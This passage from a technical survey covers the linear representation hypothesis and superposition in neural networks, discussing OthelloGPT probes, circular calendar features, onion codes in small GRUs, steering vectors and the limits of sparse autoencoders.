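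The reason is that the players alternate. For an occupied square, let s be 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then

c = s × t

| About to move | Disc is | s | t | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | 1 | 1 | black |
| Black | yours | −1 | 1 | white |
| White | mine | 1 | −1 | white |
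| White | yours | −1 | −1 | black |

Suppose the model stores s and t along separate directions. A linear probe for colour can then compute only a·s + b·t + d, for some constants a, b and d. Its outputs for the two black rows are a + b + d and −a − b + d, which average d. Its outputs for the two white rows also average d, so no cut-off can have both black rows above it and both white rows below it. A non-linear probe can compute colour with only two ReLU neurons, because c = |s + t| − 1 and |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). Nanda suspected that the original non-linear probe had learned something like this.

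This also explains why the linear colour probes levelled off at about 75%. Slightly under half of the squares are empty in an average position, and whether a square is empty does not depend on whose turn it is. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would score about 73%.

If linear colour probes fail because the players alternate turns, they should succeed when trained on only every other move. Nanda trained probes on only the odd-numbered moves or only the even-numbered ones, and they were almost perfectly accurate. They also worked reasonably well on the other half of the moves once he swapped black and white in their answers.

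The new description also made interventions simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the gradual adjustment through the non-linear probe and 2.72 with no intervention. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and left an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the non-linear method.

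Other papers have found the same format. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, by Zhang, Hazineh and Chiu, found a linear representation of opposing pieces that affects the model's choice of moves. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) rebuilt the probes and used their directions to make nearly perfect edits. *MetaOthello* (2026) extended the probing result to models trained on Othello with altered rules, although the probes did somewhat worse on models that had learned several versions of the game at once.

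### A successful prediction or a rescued hypothesis?

The original measurements still hold: linear probes for colour do badly, non-linear ones do well, and edits through the non-linear probe change the model's moves. But the description of the feature changed, and with it the conclusion that the board representation is essentially non-linear.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) re-tested the released model and compared its linear probes with a baseline that predicts the board without working out any flips, using facts such as who played on a square and how long ago. The baseline scored about 80%. The linear colour probe scored 74.5%, so its accuracy is no evidence that the model tracks flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 98.6%, which closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

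The episode can be read as a successful prediction from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store features as directions. Nanda expected this, so when the linear probes failed he thought it more likely that the model represented some simpler property linearly and that the non-linear probe computed the colours from it. He reports that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, had registered the same prediction in advance, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both Othello papers, expected a truly non-linear representation. The hypothesis therefore favoured the correct answer on a question that divided informed researchers.

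However, the prediction did not specify which property would turn out to be linear. If "mine" and "yours" had failed as well, someone could have proposed a third description, and a hypothesis that allows this after every failed test is very hard to refute. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical network that computes gravitational forces and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance non-linearly, but it represents squared distance linearly, and squared distance is what Newton's formula uses. At the extreme, one could call any weighted sum of activations a feature, which would make the hypothesis true by definition. Lee and colleagues think the Othello case shows that whether a representation counts as linear depends crucially on the choice of feature, which is one reason they want researchers to state the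 feature in advance.

The best reply is that the "mine" and "yours" labels improved the probe's score and also correctly predicted that adding a direction to the model's activations would change its moves. They also match parts of the model that weren't used to train the probes. Nanda and colleagues found that some attention heads, which move information between positions in a sequence, attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's. There would be no reason to expect this match if the labels were an arbitrary choice made to rescue the hypothesis.

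Edits through the non-linear colour probe worked almost as well as the linear edits, so successful interventions alone do not settle which description is right. The new description is favoured because the same vector works on every turn. Turning a white disc black requires a push towards "mine" when Black is about to move and towards "yours" when White is. If the model stores discs by owner, no single "black" vector can make that change on both players' turns.

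The linear finding is convincing for this model and this feature. It removes a counterexample to the strong form of the hypothesis and supports the weak form with another example, but it doesn't show that all features are linear. Nanda warned that Othello is far simpler than language and that the model is probably larger than the task requires. The case doesn't settle how long researchers should search for a better description before they accept that a feature is non-linear.

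The result is also not evidence of superposition. Two directions per square, one for whether it is occupied and one for whose disc is on it, add up to at most 128 directions, which is fewer than the layer's 512 dimensions. Because the board properties are known, the model is still a popular test for sparse autoencoders, which try to find feature directions without labels.

### How the model works out the board

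A probe can show that a layer contains the board state without showing how the model computed it. Nanda and colleagues traced the easiest part of that computation, which is determining whether a square is empty. A square stops being empty when someone plays on it and never becomes empty again, so the model only has to check whether the square appears in the list of moves. The attention heads in the first layer do most of this checking. A linear probe distinguishes empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before those heads and 98.9% just after them.

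Working out who owns a disc is harder, because each flip depends on earlier flips. An ordinary program would replay the game one move at a time, but a transformer would need about 60 layers to do that, and this one has eight. Nanda and colleagues found a linear feature for the discs that the latest move flipped. Subtracting this feature for one of those discs cut the average number of errors, measured against a board without that flip, from 1.69 to 0.49. They did not explain how the model combines flips over a whole game.

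A later proposal, from 2024, is that the model works out the state of the board by adding up many rules of thumb, each covering a small part of the board, rather than by following one compact procedure. One such rule appears to be that if someone has played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably hold the opponent's discs. The rule is sometimes wrong, and the model then reaches the correct answer only in later layers. The researchers could not rule out that the model also learned a single general algorithm. The distinction may be less sharp than it sounds, since an algorithm that has to run in a few parallel steps may look like a large collection of local checks.

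The model seems to use similar rules to get from the board to moves. The neuron that Nanda noticed responds most strongly when C0 is empty, D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds one of the current player's (he numbers the rows from 0). These squares lie on a diagonal, so this arrangement makes C0 a legal move. According to the 2024 work, neurons in three of the later layers detect about three quarters of the 1,036 line patterns that can make a move legal. Silencing one of these neurons usually had a small effect, so no single rule seems to matter much.

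Local rules are compatible with the linear account, because many weak rules can each push the residual stream along the same "mine" or "yours" direction until the total is reliable. Discovering such rules therefore changes the explanation of how the model computes the board state, but not the finding that it stores that state linearly.

The model may not always work out the board before it chooses moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct set of moves often appears in an earlier layer than the correct board, even when they checked only the squares that make each move legal. Near the end of a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so the model may be able to rely on simpler cues. Editing discs in the second half of the game still changed the moves as expected, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 for no intervention, so the model does not ignore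 the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing a two-step procedure, in which the model updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. This seems to be one of several ways the model finds legal moves.

There is also evidence that networks trained on Othello do not use the board for every task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) took models that predicted legal moves almost perfectly and trained them further on small sets of new, randomly generated outputs. A model that organised what it learned around the board should tend to give similar outputs for different lists of moves that lead to the same position. The models did not use the board in this way. This limits the claim that they have learned a general-purpose "world model" of the game, but it does not conflict with the probing results,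 which concern the original task of predicting legal moves.

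## Features that do not fit a single direction

In the Othello model, a feature that had seemed non-linear proved linear once researchers found a better way to describe the discs. Some features in other networks still seem to need something other than a single direction. Days and months form circles, some small networks store tokens by magnitude, and one language model counts characters along a curve. Researchers tested each case with interventions, so the evidence covers both what the activations contain and what the networks use.

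### Days and months on a circle

The value of a two-dimensional feature is a pair of numbers, but many such pairs are just two ordinary features grouped together. Some choice of axes may split a feature into independent parts, as might be possible for latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as breeds of dog. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls a feature *irreducible* only if no choice of axes splits it in either way.

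The researchers searched for irreducible features with sparse autoencoders, models trained to rebuild activations from a few entries in a large learned list of directions. They grouped entries with similar directions and examined the activations each group rebuilt. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B, a larger language model, had circles for days and months. The three GPT-2 circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 groups on a score for irreducibility. The researchers did not know why they found so few other multi-dimensional features that made sense to people.

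A circle suits a calendar because Sunday comes just before Monday. Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and place day k at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

The horizontal coordinate alone cannot identify the day, since Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62. With both coordinates, every day has its own point, and moving forward two days is the same rotation from any starting day.

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 questions about days and 143 of 144 about months. Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right. GPT-2 got 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, so it has the circles but does not use them successfully for this task.

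In Mistral and Llama, the researchers fitted a linear probe that maps the activation vector at the day's name onto the circle. They set the two coordinates to those of a different day and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all prompts, so that only the plane of the circle still identified a day. In early layers, this shifted the answers almost as much as replacing the entire vector with one from a prompt that named the new day. When they tried other points in the plane, Mistral's answer followed the point's angle around the circle.

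This is good evidence that both models read the starting day from the plane, but weaker evidence that they do the sum by rotating around the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work by Feucht and colleagues (2026) in which a model represents a cyclic concept as a circle but does not use the circle for the computation.

### A ring or seven spokes

If the circle represents time, points between two days should correspond to times between them. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Tuesday" lies slightly towards Monday and "very late on Tuesday" slightly towards Wednesday, and took this as a sign that the representation is continuous.

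Gupta and colleagues tested that interpretation, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 2, they moved the activation at the day's name around a fitted ring in equal steps and measured how much later activations changed. The changes were small near each day and large in between. The regions where changes were small also extended inwards and outwards from the ring, like seven spokes. Earlier studies had found that ordinary activations tend to lie in such regions, so the pattern suggests seven separate states.

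Their other experiments looked for something that might fill the gaps:

- **Time of day.** Naming an hour rotated the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" rotated it about as much. Moving halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, but an equally large push outside the plane changed it by between one and two hours.
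- **Uncertainty.** With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", activations stayed near one of the two spokes and moved towards the centre as the prompt became less certain.
- **Ordinary text.** Activations from web text were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from context that shifted all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted that shift, seven clusters remained.

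The evidence from sensitivity has limits. Part of the step pattern comes from the model's output scores for the day names, and nobody knows how reliably low sensitivity identifies ordinary activations. Days are also discrete, so a feature such as colour might still be continuous.

The spokes make the circle look more like a set of one-dimensional features. Each day has its own direction from the centre, and distance along it reflects how strongly the text indicates that day. The activations fit this description imperfectly, because adding Monday and Tuesday at half strength should give a point between their spokes, where few activations lay. Still, "day of the week" may be seven features arranged in a circle, in which case the arrangement would need explaining.

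### Tokens stored by magnitude

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, describe an encoding that departs further from the linear picture. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that process a sequence one token at a time and store all their information about earlier tokens in a single vector. The networks had to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them. Even the smallest network, with a width of 48, repeated 95% of sequences perfectly.

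The researchers first guessed that each position in the sequence had its own subspace. To test this, they swapped the supposed subspace for a position between two sequences and checked whether the network then repeated the expected mixture of the two. The swap worked in the widest networks and failed completely in the smallest. Their next guess, a subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens, explained the medium-sized networks. They then noticed that the small networks let in less of each successive token, which suggested that magnitude encodes position.

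A simplified example with two possible tokens and one dimension shows how such a code works. Let token A count as 1 and token B as 0, and scale the three positions by 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence ABA becomes 1.01. The network reads the largest part first, outputs A, and subtracts 1. The remaining 0.01 is too small for the second token to be A, so the network outputs B, then A for the third token. Csordás and colleagues call this an *onion representation* because the network peels off one layer at a time.

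No linear probe can read the third token directly. The eight possible sequences give the values 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.11, 1, 1.01, 1.1 and 1.11, and the third token alternates between B and A along this list, so no single cut-off separates sequences ending in A from those ending in B. The stored value is still a weighted sum, as in the formula for the linear representation hypothesis, but the features do not each have their own direction. "A in first place" and "A in third place" share a direction and differ only in length.

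To test the onion hypothesis, the researchers learned a vector for each token and a scale for each position. They replaced a token by adding the scaled difference between the new token's vector and the old one's. The table gives the percentage of edits that produced the intended sequence.

| Hypothesis behind the edit | Width 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
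| A subspace for each pair of tokens | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The small networks therefore use this code rather than merely containing it. The onion edit also works in the wide networks, which have linear codes, so its success alone would be weak evidence. The decisive evidence is that both linear edits fail in the small networks. A flaw in the search method does not explain these failures, since the method found linear codes in equally small networks that did not receive their own outputs as input.

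Limited space plausibly explains the difference, because a separate direction for every token in every position would require 270 directions, while the onion code requires only 30. But the code suits only tasks that recall items in a fixed order, and Csordás and colleagues did not look for it in transformers. They suspect that large language models face similar pressure to compress, but this is still a conjecture.

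### A curve for counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break a line in fixed-width text. The model receives text as tokens, which are chunks of varying length, so it has to compute how many characters the current line already contains.

The researchers found that the model represents this count on a *manifold*, here a low-dimensional curved shape in activation space. Within a group of sparse features, each feature responds to part of the curve, much as each place cell in an animal's brain responds to a particular location. The model adds up token lengths to find its place on the curve. Attention heads then "twist" the curve to estimate the distance to the end of the line. Finally, the model arranges its estimates along perpendicular directions so that a linear boundary separates the cases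 where it should break the line from those where it should not.

When the character count lies on a curve that bends around, a weighted sum of activations can peak at a chosen count, so a single neuron can detect "about 40 characters". If the count lay along one direction, any weighted sum would rise or fall steadily with it, and a single neuron could detect only thresholds such as "more than 40".

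Gurnee and colleagues confirmed their account with interventions, which showed that the model uses the curve. They also found character sequences that disrupt the model's counting. They recommend combining descriptions of features and geometry, and their own account needs both.

### Widening the meaning of "linear"

One response is that circular and curved features never seriously threatened the linear representation hypothesis. Csordás and colleagues recount that the hypothesis had come to combine the claim that networks represent features as directions with the claim that each feature is one-dimensional. Circular features challenge only the second claim. Olah (2024) argued that the first matters more, and wrote that if representations were not mathematically linear, it would be "back to the drawing board".

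The widened hypothesis replaces each direction with a small subspace:

h(x) ≈ V₁f₁(x) + V₂f₂(x) + … + Vₙfₙ(x)

Here fᵢ(x) is a short list of numbers, such as the two coordinates of a day, and the matrix Vᵢ places that list in activation space. Features are still added together, and superposition still makes sense if the subspaces of different features are nearly perpendicular. Engels and colleagues accept that the circles they found are linear in this sense.

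Allowing multidimensional features makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy. If features could have any number of dimensions, the whole activation vector could count as one feature, and the formula would hold for every network. Requiring features to be low-dimensional and irreducible prevents this, but the boundary is not sharp, because Engels and colleagues had to relax their definition into a matter of degree to apply it to real data. The definition also depends on statistics of the activations, not on what the network does with them.

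Onion codes remain a problem even for the widened hypothesis, because all nine positions share the same subspace and the network can separate them only by magnitude.

### Whether feature geometry lies outside superposition

Mendel (2024) drew a different lesson from the days of the week, which is that labelling features does not explain how their directions are arranged. Suppose a sparse autoencoder were perfect and every latent had an accurate label. Someone who knew the labels, and which latents were active on each input, could build a substitute activation space by giving each latent a random direction nearly perpendicular to the others. The substitute would contain the same features, but the days would no longer be in calendar order, so a later layer could not use that order. Copying the real directions would restore the order but would not explain it.

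On this view, the standard superposition account is incomplete because it requires only that overlaps be small and does not explain which features overlap. Mendel considered that each shape might need its own explanation, that a general theory of arrangement might supplement superposition, or that a different theory might replace it.

A replacement would also have to explain why sparse autoencoders work as well as they do. Mendel imagined a space in which sentences with similar meanings lie close together. Sentences about boats would form a cluster, and so would sentences about blue things. A method that looks for clusters would find these clusters, even though they result from how the space is organised and are not its basic parts.

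One objection is that the overlaps between all pairs of directions fully determine their arrangement, except for rotations or reflections of the whole set. A theory that predicts the overlaps would therefore also predict the geometry, and superposition might be such a theory if it accounted for which features occur together.

### How correlated features form clusters and circles

Prieto and colleagues developed such an account from their Wikipedia networks, whose features are 10,000 common words. These words occur together in patterns that a network can use, unlike the features in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, which are mostly independent.

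The derivation starts with a network that has no ReLU and reconstructs the features as WᵀWf, with each feature measured from its average. The best such network keeps the m *principal components* of the data, which are the perpendicular directions in feature space along which the data vary most. Suppose the features are so strongly correlated that the data vary along only m directions. The network then makes no error, and the interference in the reading of feature i must be

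Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ = (1 − |wᵢ|²) fᵢ

Interference from correlated features now makes up a fixed share of the correct reading. If wᵢ has a squared length of 0.3, feature i contributes 30% of its reading and correlated features contribute the other 70%.

Keeping only m principal components also requires smaller weights. The squared weights in that network add up to m, whereas filtering out interference with a ReLU requires n directions of length about 1, so the squared weights add up to roughly n. *Weight decay*, a training penalty on large weights, therefore favours keeping principal components, and so does a narrow layer.

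Correlations between months can produce a circle. January occurs more often with December and February than with August. If the correlation between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year and falls smoothly with distance, the principal components are waves around the year. Apart from a constant component, the strongest two are the slowest waves, with values cos(2πk/12) and sin(2πk/12) for month k. A network that keeps this pair places the months on a circle in calendar order, even though the task does not require a circle. Words from the same topic form clusters because they vary together, which gives them similar directions.

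The predicted shapes appeared even though real data fit this description only approximately and the trained networks have a ReLU. In a network of width 1,000, the months formed a circle, and a linear decoder recovered them with an R² of 0.98. Words formed clear topic clusters at width 200 and weaker ones at width 800, and adding weight decay at the larger width brought the clusters back.

Many words relied on both mechanisms. "Beatles" was almost unrecoverable when it was the only active word, but in real passages its R² exceeded 0.5, because words such as the band members' surnames raised its reading. A negative bias and the ReLU suppressed false readings in similar passages without the word.

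### Telling a correlated set from a two-dimensional feature

A circle can also arise without correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained one network to do modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock) and another to give the compass direction from one US city to another. No pair of inputs appeared more than once, so the inputs had no correlations. The first network still arranged numbers on circles, because its task requires trigonometric values, and the second still formed a map, because its task requires coordinates.

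Prieto and colleagues call the month words *presence-coding* features, since each records whether something is there. Coordinates are *value-coding* features, whose numerical values enter the computation. The two accounts make different predictions:

| Change | Correlated presence features | A truly two-dimensional feature |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cyclic correlations from the data | The circle should disappear | The circle should remain if the task needs it |
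| Widen the layer | The features should separate and the circle dissolve | The circle should remain |

In an experiment with 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle, the arrangement of the features depended on network width, as predicted. Networks with a ReLU arranged them in a circle at widths below 6, in opposite pairs at widths from 6 to 10, and in perpendicular directions at width 12.

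Interventions on a single plane are less informative here. In the city network, replacing everything except the coordinates with its average lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing the coordinates lowered it to 22%. This confirms that the network uses the plane, but seven correlated features squeezed into a plane would give similar results, so the language-model results for days of the week fit either account. Empty gaps between the days do not settle the question either, because modular addition also has only whole numbers as inputs.

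A language model may represent the days of the week as a circle for two reasons at once. Their names have cyclic correlations in text, and treating them as positions in a cycle helps a model answer questions about dates. The correlations may create a circle that later layers then learn to use. Retraining a language model on text without those correlations would help separate the two explanations.

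The correlation account weakens Mendel's claim that the arrangement of features lies outside superposition, because it derives circles and clusters from the same pressure to share dimensions. But the account is incomplete. The experiments use small networks that only reconstruct their input, so there is no later layer that could benefit from the shapes. Prieto and colleagues treat value-coding shapes as a separate phenomenon that exists without superposition. A short rule about how far apart months are in the year predicts their circle, but for 10,000 words the explanation may be little more than a very large table of correlations.

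### Smith's case against the strong form

Lewis Smith, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, made a broader criticism in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Smith accepts that there is considerable evidence for the weak form, but objects to a plan that many researchers seem to follow, which is to list all of a model's features and treat the list as a complete description of the model. That plan works only if the strong form is true and every feature has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation.

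Smith doubts both requirements. A model that stores three colours and three shapes needs only six features, but a large enough sparse autoencoder could instead learn nine, one for each coloured shape. A longer list of features may therefore reflect less understanding. A program may also contain a variable that counts how often a step has run. The variable matters to the computation, but it makes no sense to someone who looks only at the program's inputs and outputs.

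Smith borrows an argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can know something *tacitly*, without storing it explicitly. A chess player may have a mental picture of the board. If choosing a move from that picture required a second picture, the second would require a third, and so on, so at some point the system must simply be disposed to act in the right way. Similarly, a network's knowledge of how knights move might be spread across many small circuits, with no feature in its activations that represents the rule. In that case, even a perfect method would not find a direction for every fact the model knows.

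The best reply is that these arguments count more against a complete list of features than against linear representation. The strong form is about what a network represents in its activations, and a rule in its weights is not a represented feature. The Othello model seems to read and write each board square along a direction, and a chess network could do the same while applying tacit rules. Smith also grants that every feature could be linear even if many meant nothing to people.

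A defender could use this reply to dismiss any awkward case, by saying that the network does not really represent the feature. Interventions provide an independent check. Onion codes pass it, because changing the stored token changes what the network repeats, so they challenge the strong form more directly than tacit knowledge does.

### When a single direction works

Some studies have asked under what conditions linear representations appear. Merullo and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Lee and colleagues, studied facts in two language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B. They found linear representations for relations whose members often occur together in text, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives.

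This suggests that linearity depends partly on training data, so a result for common facts may not extend to rare ones. It does not show that models store rare facts non-linearly, since a model may have learned them poorly or not at all. Prieto and colleagues found a related pattern in one of their word-list networks, where a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words in superposition but another 4,073 needed a non-linear decoder.

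According to Lee and colleagues, linear probing and steering for sentiment work best in the middle layers and less well near the output. They also cite Jiang and colleagues (2024), who argue that the standard training objective encourages linear structure, but this argument, like Park and colleagues' proof, covers only the last layer. Lee and colleagues' survey lists further exceptions, including spiral representations of numbers and of the periodic table.

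Another kind of evidence comes from *steering vectors*, which are fixed vectors that researchers add to a model's activations to make some behaviour more or less likely. They often work on average but have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some inputs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality.

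Each steering vector was the average difference between activations for answers that showed a behaviour and answers that did not. Steering was more reliable when the differences being averaged pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the vector. Braun also built vectors from seven kinds of prompt. For the same behaviour, these vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others.

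Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates a non-linear representation. The measurements fit that explanation, but they also fit others. For example, a behaviour such as agreeableness may combine several linear features that different questions activate in different proportions, which would also make the differences point in different directions. Based on these results, researchers can check a steering vector before relying on it by measuring how closely the differences from its training examples align.

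### Which forms of the hypothesis survive

The onion code refutes the strong form as a claim about all neural networks, because small GRUs depend on a known variable that has no direction of its own. But nobody has shown that transformers use such codes, so it does not refute the strong form for language models.

Whether language models have features that are not one-dimensional depends on what counts as one feature. The circle for the days of the week is a counterexample if the day of the week is a single feature. If each day is a separate feature, all seven can still be one-dimensional, but this does not explain their order around the circle. The character count is a better counterexample because the model transforms its curve as a whole, which makes it harder to divide into separate features. Both the circle and the curve are compatible with the broader hypothesis that features occupy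 small subspaces and add up.

Smith's wording of the strong form also allows "the vast majority" of features rather than all. Isolated counterexamples cannot refute that version, and testing it would require an estimate of how common counterexamples are. They do not refute the weak form either, since many features do have directions that researchers can read and change.

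## What sparse autoencoders show about superposition

Toy models can store more features than they have dimensions, but researchers choose the features in those models. In a language model they have to find the features, and their main tool for this since 2023 has been the sparse autoencoder, which Engels and colleagues used to find the calendar circles. Sparse autoencoders typically produce far more directions with recognisable meanings than the model has dimensions. Many researchers take this as evidence of superposition, but the strength of that evidence depends on how closely those directions match the features the network uses.

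### How a sparse autoencoder works

Once n exceeds m, infinitely many weighted sums of the feature directions give the same activation vector h, so ordinary algebra can't recover the weights even if all the directions are known. Sparsity adds the missing constraint, because if few features are active on any input, the right combination probably uses few directions.

A sparse autoencoder looks for such combinations and learns the directions at the same time. Researchers choose a number of latents L, usually much larger than m, and train two formulas:

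zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + aᵢ)

ĥ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_L d_L

The first formula is the *encoder*, which determines how active latent i is. The second is the *decoder*, which rebuilds the activation vector from the directions dᵢ. The full list of directions is the *dictionary*. Training adjusts the vectors eᵢ and dᵢ and the constants aᵢ and c to minimise the average of

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ|dᵢ|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, and λ sets how heavily.

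This penalty distorts the latents' values. Suppose a single feature with value f is active, and its latent has value z and the correct direction, with length 1. The loss is then (f − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = f − λ/2, so the latent's value is always too low. Newer variants limit activity in other ways. A *JumpReLU* autoencoder sets each latent to zero below a learned threshold and leaves it unchanged above it. *TopK* keeps only the k most active latents on each input, and *BatchTopK* keeps the most active ones across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. *Matryoshka* autoencoders nest small dictionaries inside larger ones.

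Researchers usually score the result by its *explained variance*, which is R² applied to the whole activation vector.

### Twelve million latents

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained the best-known dictionaries, three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The largest had about 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 of them were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. About 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million that were.

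Many of the latents had clear themes. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, although the dictionary's training data contained only text. Others responded to sarcasm or to errors in code. Several could also be used to steer the model. When the researchers raised the activity of the bridge latent, Claude kept bringing up the bridge.

A latent that reliably responds to a topic meets L1, the lowest of the six levels of claim. Steering with the latent partly meets L5, since the behaviour changes as expected, but steering doesn't trace the pathway that produces the change. As with the refusal direction, successful steering doesn't show that the latent's direction is exactly right.

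Anthropic does not publish the width of Claude 3 Sonnet, but language models are typically thousands of neurons wide. The layer would therefore store something like 12 million features in superposition if every latent matched a feature of the network, different latents matched different features, and latents with clear themes never appeared for any other reason.

The number of live latents can't be treated as an estimate of n, because it mostly follows the dictionary size that the researchers chose. On the same layer of the same model, the two smaller dictionaries had about one million and four million latents, of which about 1.0 million and 2.7 million were live. Some of this growth may be real, since Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries.

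### Splitting and absorption

A dictionary can have more latents than the layer has dimensions even when there is no superposition. To extend Smith's example of three colours and three shapes, suppose a layer of width 6 stores the six properties along perpendicular directions of length 1, and every input shows one coloured shape. A dictionary that matches the network has six latents, two of which are active on each input with a value of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A dictionary with a separate latent for each of the nine combinations needs only one active latent per input. The "red square" latent, for example, points along the sum of the red and square directions, rescaled to length 1. Its value is √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ.

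Both dictionaries can rebuild every input perfectly, so the training objective favours the one with nine latents. A researcher would find nine latents with clear meanings in a six-dimensional layer and might wrongly infer superposition. With ten colours and ten shapes, this *feature splitting* would turn 20 features into 100 latents.

Whether the layer meets the definition of superposition depends on what we count as features. If "red square" and the other combinations count, they meet both conditions, because their directions overlap and a decoder with a cut-off can recover each of them. The layer is free of superposition only if the features are colours and shapes, and we cannot determine from the dictionary alone which description the network uses.

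The same penalty causes *feature absorption*, which Chanin and colleagues documented in 2025. Suppose a network stores "animal" and "dog" along perpendicular directions, and both are active on texts about dogs. With one latent for each direction, the penalty on such a text would again be 2λ. It falls to 1.41λ if the "dog" latent points along the sum of the two directions and the "animal" latent stays inactive. The "animal" latent then responds to cats and horses but not to dogs. Its most activating texts would all be about animals, so a researcher would probably label it "animal" and then miss every dog when using it to detect animals.

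### When a dictionary can find the true directions

*A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) combines two theories to explain why dictionaries might succeed. Identifiability theory gives conditions under which networks trained for classification represent the underlying features up to a linear map. Compressed sensing adds the condition described earlier, a width on the order of k log(n/k) for k active features out of n.

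Neither guarantee fully applies to a sparse autoencoder trained on a language model. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), an earlier version of the work, acknowledges that the identifiability theorem assumes as many dimensions as features, which rules out the superposition that makes dictionaries necessary. Compressed sensing assumes that the feature directions are already known, but a sparse autoencoder has to learn them.

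*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified autoencoder fully recovers the features when they are extremely sparse. When they are less sparse, recovery can fail even if the directions are right. In one of the paper's examples, the first of three features has its own dimension, while the other two point in opposite directions along a second dimension. True values of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 are recovered as 0.5, 0.2 and 0. No decoder could do better on this input, because values of 1.0 and 0.8 for the second and third features produce the same activations in the layer as 0.2 and 0. The autoencoder has identified the directions, as L3 requires, but it cannot recover the values as L2 requires unless features that share a dimension are rarely active together.

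Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether sparse autoencoders recover known directions from artificial data. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation vector a weighted sum of about 20 of these directions. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with the correct number of latents and the correct target for how many should be active. A true direction counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8, where 1 means the two point the same way.

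When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 0.67 of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions (three out of 3,200 for BatchTopK), while TopK recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four explained about 0.71 of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them belonging to the most common features.

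A dictionary can therefore rebuild activations fairly well even when its directions are almost entirely wrong, so explained variance is poor evidence for L3. TopK's success is evidence for L3, but only because the true directions were available for comparison. On a real language model, TopK had no clear advantage over the other kinds of autoencoder in the tests described below.

The artificial data may have been unusually crowded. With n = 3,200 features and k = 20 active at once, k log(n/k) is about 101, and the width was 100. The formula is only a rough guide because it leaves out a constant factor, but it suggests the test was near the limit of what any decoder could read. If a layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, held 73,728 features with 160 active at once, the same formula would give about 980, well below the layer's width of 2,304. Korznikov and colleagues argue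 that real data can only be harder because real features are correlated. Correlation may make real data harder, but real layers could still be less crowded.

### Different dictionaries from different seeds

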